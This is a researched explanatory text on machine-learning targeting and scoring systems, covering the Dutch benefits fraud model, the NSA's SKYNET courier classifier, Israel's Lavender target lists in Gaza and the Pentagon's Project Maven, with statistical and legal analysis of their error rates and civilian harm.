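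The project manager wanted another year of testing, but the city official in charge ended the pilot in November 2023. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consulting by Deloitte. Stopping was defensible, since the model had shown no clear benefit to justify the risk. Smart Check's failure is evidence against this model, but only weak evidence that people do the job fairly. Applicants went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

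### Compensation and new rules

Recognised victims of the Dutch scandal receive at least €30,000 each, and the privacy regulator fined the tax authority in 2021. As of December 2024, the government had still not decided whether to compensate people separately for being selected by the model. Under the harshest rule, parents could lose the whole benefit over a small shortfall. The country's highest administrative court had long accepted this but reversed itself in October 2019, and parliament added a hardship clause in 2020.

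Michigan's $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024. It covered only claimants whose pay or assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, and about 8,100 people were listed as eligible, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The average was less than $2,500 each before legal fees, on top of earlier refunds. The case also changed the law when Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of due process. Australia refunded or cancelled the Robodebt debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, then agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

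The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems that public authorities use to assess benefit claims as high-risk and provides for their registration. The Dutch benefits office still uses software to look for claims that need attention. In a 2021 trial with 500 rent benefit claims, the office replaced learned weights with signs that staff had chosen, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. The caseworker could see why the software had picked a claim, and told the claimant.

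## SKYNET and the search for terrorist couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had only seven known couriers to learn from when it tried to train a program to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan, while the Dutch benefits office had trained its fraud model on thousands of past claims. Couriers were valuable targets because they could lead to the group's leaders. The CIA had located Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier through cell phone calling patterns.

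The NSA's SKYNET program has the same name as the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 slides that the whistleblower Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published.

### From phone records to a score

SKYNET analyzed metadata, which shows when and where people used their phones and which numbers they contacted, but not what they said. The analysts took about 55 million numbers that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. One person can use several numbers, so this is not a count of people.

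Intelligence agencies can also look for suspects by call chaining, which follows calls from a known suspect to that person's contacts, and then to those contacts' own contacts. SKYNET was deliberately designed to look instead for unknown people who used their phones as couriers did, which might reveal someone who had never called a known suspect.

The analysts calculated 80 features for each number. For example, the number of cell sites a phone had connected to showed that couriers travelled more than most people. A second NSA presentation, which The Intercept describes, lists frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only received calls, overnight trips and visits to airports. It also includes the question of who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back within a month, and whom they called on arrival. *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* (Anwar and Klonowska,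 2025) adds phones that were rarely used or often switched off.

The first version of SKYNET averaged the known couriers' features and ranked all other phone numbers by how close they were to that average. It worked badly, so the analysts tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone visited more than 20 cell sites in a week and whether most of its calls were incoming. Training selects the questions that best separate couriers from everyone else.

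A single tree tends to fit its training examples too closely. A random forest therefore combines hundreds of trees, each built from a random sample of the examples and limited to a random subset of features at each question. The score is the share of trees that vote "courier", so a phone number with 430 votes from 500 trees would score 0.86. Combining the trees partly cancels out their individual mistakes, but it doesn't make up for a lack of examples. With six couriers in the training data, a typical tree in a standard forest is built from only about four of them.

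### The test on seven couriers

To test the forest, the analysts held out one of the seven courier numbers, trained it on the other six and 100,000 random Pakistani numbers, and scored the held-out number. They repeated this for each courier. They assumed that the random numbers belonged to ordinary people, which is reasonable because couriers are so rare.

They then set the threshold so that the model missed half of the couriers, and counted how many ordinary numbers scored above it. The right-hand columns below show each rate applied to all 55 million numbers, and how many of the 500 top-scoring numbers the NSA already had under surveillance.

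| Method | False alarm rate | False alarms in 55 million | Already under surveillance, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking numbers at random | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, extra training data | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

The extra training data came from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". The analysts extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. This enlarged the set of examples but made it less reliable, since a number in such a report might belong to a courier's relative. Choosing numbers by their travel also made the model more likely to treat travel as a sign of guilt.

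### What a flag would have been worth

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent, the model's precision could be low, because precision also depends heavily on how many couriers there were, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. If 1,000 of the 55 million numbers belonged to couriers, the model would find 500 of them and wrongly flag about 4,400 others, so its precision would be 500 ÷ 4,900, or about 10 per cent.

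| Courier numbers in Pakistan (assumed) | Found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

At the lower rate, half of the flags would be correct only if there were about 8,800 courier numbers. That seems far too many for people who carried messages for a small group of leaders in hiding. If there were 100 courier numbers, which is more plausible, about 99 of every 100 flagged numbers would belong to people who weren't couriers.

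The same figures also show why an intelligence agency might want such a model. At the lower false alarm rate, a courier's number is 6,250 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary one (0.5 ÷ 0.00008). If there are 100 courier numbers, the model narrows the search from 55 million numbers to about 4,450, of which 50 belong to couriers. That list is a useful start if someone then checks each number carefully and drops those of innocent people, but it would be indefensible as grounds for arresting or killing anyone.

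*Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) argues that anyone searching for rare but very dangerous people has to accept many false alarms to avoid misses, then narrow the list in a second step. At its reported setting, SKYNET produced many misses as well as many false alarms. Once such a system is in use, its operators can't easily count the misses, because they don't know who the undetected couriers are.

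Using more features doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that makes 1,000 comparisons for each person, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of a coincidental match. An innocent person would have five matches on average. If the system flags anyone with at least 15, it will still flag about 226 of one million innocent people. Requiring all 1,000 matches would practically eliminate false alarms, but it would miss any real suspect who differed from the profile in even one respect.

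### Why the test was weak

All these calculations assume that the NSA's error rates are correct, but Patrick Ball, the director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, questioned them. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objection that there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model. He added that the NSA's assessment was worthless if it had used the same records to train and test it. He told SC Magazine that a random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

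His point about reusing records can apply only to the ordinary phone numbers. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that the NSA did not appear to have tested SKYNET on new data, but the slides show that it held out each courier in turn. They don't show whether it also tested on fresh ordinary numbers. If the forest had been trained on those 100,000 numbers as harmless examples, it would have given them low scores, and the reported false alarm rate would be too low.

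The shortage of couriers is harder to excuse. The threshold was set to catch half of the seven, so it depended on the scores of one or two phones. If a model catches four couriers out of seven, the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate runs from 18 to 90 per cent. The false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent is also based on a small count, about eight numbers in 100,000, and a slightly different score for one courier could have changed it several times over.

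Another measure in the slides, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by each courier's position in the ranking. If even one of the seven couriers had ranked first, the average would have been at least 1/7. The forest achieved 1/9.9, so none did. The extra training data reduced the false alarm rate but also lowered this average to 1/14.

The seven may also have resembled each other more than they resembled other couriers. If several worked for the same leader or followed the same routes, a model trained on six of them could find the seventh and still miss a courier in another city. Holding out one courier at a time can't detect this problem. The analysts also compared several methods and sets of features on the same seven phones, and the best of several attempts usually does worse on new cases.

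A separate check was how many of the top 500 numbers were already under surveillance. There were 21, about 33 times the 0.64 expected by chance. But that chance figure implies that the NSA was already monitoring roughly 70,000 of the 55 million numbers, far more than there can have been couriers. The visible part of the list included supposed members of the Taliban and of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Finding such people shows that the model agreed with earlier suspicions, some of which may have been wrong. Some of the 21 may also have been among the extra training examples, since those came from the NSA's reports.

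The slides compare SKYNET only with picking phone numbers at random. The useful comparison would be with human analysts who had the same amount of time and could use call chaining.

### The journalist who looked like a courier

Of the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast, so he had good reason to travel and make calls much as a courier would.

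On the public evidence, Zaidan was a false alarm. The precision table treats false alarms as random, but a model that detects courier-like behaviour will tend to flag people whose honest work involves the same places and contacts. The CPJ (2015), a press freedom group, pointed out that journalists in Pakistan routinely interview militants. Aid workers, drivers and traders could have similar travel patterns.

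Human review might not have corrected the mistake. Zaidan was already listed in a US database of more than a million suspected terrorists, so an analyst who looked him up would have found apparent confirmation. But the database entry and the high score may both have resulted from his reporting. In that case they were not independent evidence, and the score should have added little to the entry.

Following Zaidan could still have been useful. In a 2010 letter, bin Laden warned that the Americans might track journalists, especially Zaidan, to find the people they met. An agency that wanted only to find bin Laden might not have cared whether Zaidan was a courier or a reporter, but the difference mattered a great deal to Zaidan, and surveillance alone could have exposed his sources.

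### Did SKYNET kill thousands of people?

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeats a claim that spread widely in 2016. The claim relies on a count of 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drone strikes since 2004. That count starts eight years before the slides, which describe an experiment and do not connect any of the deaths to a SKYNET score. The figure of 99,000 is the number of false alarms the higher rate would produce if the NSA had flagged every phone number above the threshold, not a count of victims or known suspects. SiliconANGLE (2016) mistakenly pairs it with the lower rate, which gives 4,400.

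The slides call the results preliminary and say much work remains. They measure success by how many top-scoring numbers the NSA was already monitoring, and mention "many untasked selectors", meaning numbers not yet under surveillance. This suggests that the list was meant to guide surveillance. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine he expected that human analysts made the final decisions, though he was guessing from how organisations normally use such programs.

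Anwar and Klonowska state that some people on SKYNET's list became targets of drone attacks. They rely mostly on The Intercept's report, the slides and court papers, none of which documents such a case. No public document shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. That link between score and strike is central to the reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system for listing targets in Gaza.

The fear behind the exaggerated claims was still reasonable. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". American policy also allowed strikes on people whose full names were unknown, if officials had used all reasonably available means to identify them. SKYNET's output, along with other intelligence, could have contributed to a decision to strike. Almost no credible information about the program has emerged since 2016, including whether it has ended.

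### Zaidan and Kareem in court

In March 2017 Zaidan sued the US government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria. Both believed they were on a "kill list" of people the United States had approved as targets. Zaidan based his claim on SKYNET, and Kareem based his on five strikes that had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016.

In June 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Zaidan v. Trump* that Zaidan lacked standing to sue in federal court, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The judge let him cite the leaked material despite the government's objection, and assumed that he was on a SKYNET list. But Zaidan had not shown that people on the SKYNET list were also on a kill list, or named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had tried to kill. He did not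 appeal.

The judge allowed part of Kareem's case to continue. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security, and the judge dismissed the case in September 2019. Kareem appealed. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Henderson (2021) wrote for the appeals court that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States launched any of the five strikes or that any of them targeted him, and that Syrian government forces or their allies were more likely responsible. The court therefore ordered the case dismissed for lack of standing and did not rule on the state secrets privilege.

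No court decided whether either man was on a kill list or whether SKYNET's method was sound. Zaidan's loss is good evidence that nobody had publicly linked the scores to strikes, but weak evidence on whether a link existed. He knew about his score only because of a leak, and the government held any evidence of how it had used the score.

Judges have a reason to require more than suspicion, since otherwise anyone near a war could force the government to reveal its targets. But this requirement leaves people with secret scores almost no way to contest those scores before being harmed by them. Eric Loomis, by contrast, knew his COMPAS rating and could appeal his sentence, and in the SyRI case the Dutch court counted the lack of verifiable information against the state. Scott Robbins's objection to unexplained accusations applies even more strongly when people may never learn that they were accused.

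People who can point to visible treatment are more likely to get a hearing. MLFA's *Watchlist Victory* describes how the Jibril family established standing to challenge their treatment as air travellers, because their history made it likely that they would soon fly again. But a hearing doesn't guarantee success. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026), the same appeals court that ruled against Kareem, declined to remove Khalid from the No Fly List. A lower court had dismissed his separate challenge to the Terrorist Watchlist because winning it would have automatically removed him from the No Fly List, which only the appeals court had the power to do.

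## Lavender and the target lists in Gaza

No public document links a SKYNET score to a drone strike, but six Israeli intelligence officers have said that scores from a program called Lavender routinely led to air strikes on people in Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported their accounts in *‘Lavender’*, for the Israeli news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. All six officers, who remain anonymous, served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel in that attack and abducted 240. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Gaza's health authorities put the number of Palestinians killed at more than 73,000.

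### How people got a rating

In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one, find the address and establish when the person was there, which was manageable for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as this kind of target, which meant tens of thousands of people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel didn't know who the junior members were, because it hadn't routinely tracked them.

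Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

In its analysis of the Israeli tools, Human Rights Watch says Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Its evidence is a February 2023 lecture about Lavender, or a tool based on the same technology, by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In positive-unlabelled learning, the army labels the known militants and leaves everyone else unlabelled. Most of the unlabelled people are civilians, but some are unidentified militants. The program learns what distinguishes the known militants and ranks everyone else by how closely they resemble those militants.

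Turning resemblance into a probability also requires assuming that the known militants are typical of all militants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people share a profile and 60 of them are known militants. If the army has identified a fifth of all militants, and was equally likely to identify any of them, then about 300 of the 1,000 are militants. But if militants with this profile were easier to spot, and the army already knew half of them, only 120 are. Since Lavender's purpose was to find junior members whom Israel hadn't tracked, the known militants were probably not typical of the unknown ones.

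### The Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

The army used Lavender alongside other systems that did different jobs.

| System | What it picks out | What an officer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | People who resemble known militants | Names with ratings |
| The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Buildings and other structures, such as tunnels and suspected militants' homes | A list of possible targets |
| "Where's Daddy?" | The moment a marked person reaches a place, often the family home | An alert |

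Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", which tracks people's phones. Phones don't reliably show where a person is, especially in a war, when people lose them, swap them or lend them to relatives. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family.

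### A threshold that moved

Officers set the minimum rating at which the army could attack someone. According to B., superiors constantly demanded more targets, and on days when too few people had high enough ratings, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The list peaked at 37,000 people, but its length kept changing. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list filled up with police officers and civil defence workers, who B. said did not really endanger soldiers. The figure of 37,000 is therefore the number of potential targets under one threshold and one definition, not a count of militants or of people the army killed.

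A threshold should reflect how bad each kind of error is. According to B., Lavender's threshold depended partly on how many targets the army wanted that day, but mistakenly killing a civilian is just as bad when targets are scarce.

### What the 10 per cent measured

At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

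The 90 per cent figure measures precision. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked in error. They would make up about 0.16 per cent of the Gaza residents who were not militants, which is close to the false alarm rate of SKYNET's first random forest. Lavender's precision was far higher than SKYNET's because militants are much more common in Gaza than couriers were among Pakistan's phone users.

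Sampling error makes little difference to this estimate. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate would run from about 7 to 14 per cent. The moving threshold matters more, because one check early in the war can't show how accurate later lists were. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, of whom 10 per cent are errors, and a looser one adds 17,000 people with lower ratings, of whom 30 per cent are errors. The longer list then contains 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent.

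The definition of a militant was also loose. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting Israel, so many people worked for it without being fighters. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they counted such people as correct results. If 15 of every 90 results counted as correct were such people, Lavender's precision in finding actual fighters would have been 75 per cent. Including these workers in the training data also made the program more likely to mark other civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

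The 10 per cent also doesn't show whether Lavender made more mistakes than people would have. The army hasn't published an error rate for its older, slower process, which dealt with senior commanders about whom the army knew much more. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument for the machine, since grief and anger can distort judgement and a formula has neither. But people who had just lost friends still set the threshold and the rules for using the list. B. also said the machine's coldness "made it easier", which suggests that the machine removed some of the officers' reluctance along with their bias.

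### People as the "human bottleneck"

The idea behind such a system appeared in *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Human Rights Watch identifies as Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200. Sariel argued that an army at war needs thousands of targets, and that people can't process enough information to produce them, however many work on it. He called this a "human bottleneck", both in finding new targets and in approving them. He proposed a "target machine" that would learn from hundreds or thousands of features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. People would still decide whether to attack.

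Software can find candidates faster than people can. Israeli officers have said that their tools produce as many targets in days as once took a year. But the longer the list, the less time analysts have to approve each name. Analysts with 100 hours between them can spend an hour on each of 100 names, six minutes on each of 1,000, or 20 seconds on each of 18,000.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to the voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. This check could never catch a wrongly marked man. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". For these junior targets, the rating in effect determined who could be attacked, although an officer still had to consider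 how many civilians a strike would kill. The older process was slow largely because officers were checking the evidence, so speeding it up meant losing that safeguard.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. In a later statement, the IDF said it was "completely false" that Lavender and the Gospel select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to break international law.

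Much of this is compatible with what the officers described. A directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure to produce targets spend 20 seconds on each. The officers also didn't claim that the software launched attacks by itself. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary published by Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

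The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In the 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's head of data science and AI described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. Perhaps the IDF uses the name Lavender only for a database and calls the ranking tool something else. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

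### What commanders chose

Even with a perfectly accurate list of militants, an army must still decide where to attack them, which weapon to use, and how many other deaths to accept. The officers told Abraham that the army preferred to bomb junior militants at home, usually at night, because its surveillance could easily link people to houses. It used unguided bombs that destroyed the whole building and saved its expensive precision bombs for more important targets.

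Two officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In the past, it had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. Abraham reports that the army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders, and that in October 2023 it authorised about 300 to kill the brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

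These rules could matter far more than Lavender's errors. An officer called A. gave the example of one militant at home with ten civilians, mostly women and children. Suppose the army bombs 100 homes, each with one marked man and ten civilians, and ten of the marked men are not militants. If everyone inside dies, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. If Lavender made no mistakes and the army spared those ten homes, the strikes would still kill 900 civilians.

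The army also used crude software to estimate how many civilians were in a house. The program reduced the number of people who lived there before the war by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. If half seemed to have left, a house with ten residents counted as holding five people. But the house might have been empty, or full of relatives who had fled from elsewhere. Like Australia's Robodebt, the program treated an average as if it were true of each individual case. One officer said the army bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

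Sometimes the intended target wasn't there either. One officer described a man who was at home at eight in the evening but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. Two other families with children were in the building. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after such a strike to find out who had died. For junior targets the army dropped this check to save time, so it often didn't know whether it had killed the target or how many other people had died.

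Israel blames civilian deaths largely on Hamas, which it accuses of using civilians as human shields. The six officers agreed that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and schools and keeps military equipment near civilian buildings. But they said the army routinely bombed suspected militants in family homes where no military activity was taking place.

### Whether the strikes needed the machine

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that Israel's leaders wanted mass killing and that AI gave them the means and an appearance of legality. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was reportedly told that the air force had hit 1,500 targets and asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff said the army didn't have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied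 that he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

If the account is accurate, it is better evidence of what the government wanted than of what AI made possible. A leader willing to bomb without targets could have destroyed much of Gaza without Lavender. But the program was probably essential for the strikes on thousands of junior militants whom Israel couldn't otherwise have identified.

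Ben Daniel also argues that greater precision can lead to more deaths by making more attacks easier to justify. The military said the Gospel helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). But if each strike killed half as many civilians and there were three times as many strikes, 50 per cent more civilians would die.

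Commanders could also stop the practice, and by April 2024, Abraham reported, the army no longer mass-produced junior targets to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure and a need to save munitions. Most homes had also been damaged or destroyed by then, and displacement had made the tracking software less useful. The account gives no indication that Lavender had become better or worse at rating people.

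### What the law requires

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish between fighters and civilians and to presume that people are civilians. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Human Rights Watch doesn't classify the Israeli tools as autonomous weapons, because a person separately decides whether to attack. But it concludes that positive-unlabelled learning is inadequate for identifying lawful targets and relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too strong as a technical criticism, since an army can measure such a model's precision by checking enough of its results. The legal problem is that the presumption of civilian status protects each person on a list, even if the list is 90 per cent accurate. An analyst might have discovered that a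 phone had changed hands by looking at the evidence, but not just by hearing a man's voice.

Human Rights Watch says that attacks harming civilians would violate the laws of war, and could be war crimes, if officers acted on the tools' output without enough scrutiny. It couldn't document when or where the army had used the tools, so it reached no finding about any particular strike. The officers' accounts strengthen the case that the army took too few precautions. One officer defended skipping checks on junior militants, saying they weren't worth the time, but the army did take the time to verify senior ones. It could therefore have checked more targets by making fewer strikes.

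In *Automating civilian harm*, a June 2026 paper, the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argue that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations. They explain this argument in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Ben Daniel describes a problem that better checks wouldn't solve. The law applies to each attack separately, so thousands of strikes could each seem proportionate to the officer approving them while together killing an enormous number of civilians.

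### Later testimony and a second list

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. One had helped to develop Lavender and admitted having been "uncomfortable", according to The National (2026). Balmer reports that officers also said the army gathered data from thousands of hacked phones, and that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger a strike. The IDF did not immediately respond to his request for comment.

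The film supports the 2024 investigation but isn't fully independent of it, since Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the testimony. It also gives a different error rate. Screen Daily reports that officers considered 15 per cent acceptable, which would mean about 5,550 mistakes in a list of 37,000. Abraham told the magazine that mistakes were not the main issue, because the army had killed most civilians knowingly.

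+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified database of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considers active militants. The army confirmed that the database exists. Intelligence sources said the names came from captured documents belonging to the armed groups, which the journalists couldn't verify. The database lists more people than Lavender did at its peak of 37,000, so Lavender's number of suspects was not absurd, but this doesn't show that it marked the right people.

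If 83 per cent of the dead were civilians, the army killed nearly five civilians for every militant. The civilian share would be lower if the register omitted many dead militants. The register also covers deaths from every kind of attack, so it can't show how many civilians died because Lavender had marked them by mistake and how many died because they lived with someone Lavender had marked correctly.

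## Project Maven and the Minab school strike

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting program, began in 2017 as an attempt to have software spot people and vehicles in drone video. By 2026 it included the system that American forces used to plan air strikes on Iran. That system reportedly recommended striking a site that had become a primary school.

### Detecting objects and planning strikes

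*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes two main parts of Maven. One is a set of computer vision models that detect objects in images. The Pentagon and its contractors trained them on large amounts of drone video and satellite imagery, and the military then runs them on its own feeds. A model like this typically draws a box around part of a picture, labels it "vehicle" or "person", and gives the label a score. The user sees only the boxes that score above a threshold.

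The other part is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It puts information from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one screen. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* counts nine sensor systems. Staff plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the system identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. A commander still has to approve each strike, so Maven is a decision support system.

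The two parts can fail in different ways. A vision model may label a tractor as a tank. The planning software can show a commander a record that was already wrong when the software received it, even if no model has misread an image.

Only the vision models have a published comparison with human performance. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Image recognition has improved since then. The figures also combine misses with false alarms, which have very different consequences when a label may lead to a strike. Still, they suggest that the case for Maven in 2024 rested on the volume of imagery it could process, since human analysts were more accurate.

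### From Google to Iran

Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner on Maven. It withdrew in 2018 after protests about its part in AI targeting, and Palantir replaced it. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026, reports that the military introduced Maven's models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, before Google withdrew.

The military first publicly connected Maven with particular strikes in February 2024, according to Airwars. That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said computer vision had helped identify targets in Iraq. Those strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*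 (2026) describes him as the first civilian killed in strikes the military had acknowledged carrying out with AI's help.

In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which secures its use across the military.

### The vehicle near Baghdadi's compound

Manson's book connects Maven with strikes including one in October 2019, when American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance equipment was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm worker called Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid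 Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If Manson and Barakat are both right, the model correctly detected a vehicle. It could not distinguish whether the people inside were fighters or farm workers, and a test of object recognition does not measure that. A model that misses fewer vehicles than people do will show a commander more vehicles, and during a raid the commander may have little time to find out who is in them.

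### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Advocates say AI makes targeting more accurate and so protects civilians. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Shabibi used its data to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The deaths per strike can be calculated from the first two rows.

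| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The evidence that each strike became more dangerous to civilians is weak. The reported shares are consistent with strikes harming civilians in 9 of 64 cases in the earlier period and 31 of 153 in the later one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

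Strikes did increase, but Maven was not the only change. Shortly before it arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths even without the software.

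The title of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is accurate about the timing, but it suggests that AI caused the increase, which the data can't support. Shabibi acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. A useful study would compare strikes that relied on Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

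The death count is also uncertain, but the official figure is much less believable. As of February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. Its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019, according to The Intercept (2020).

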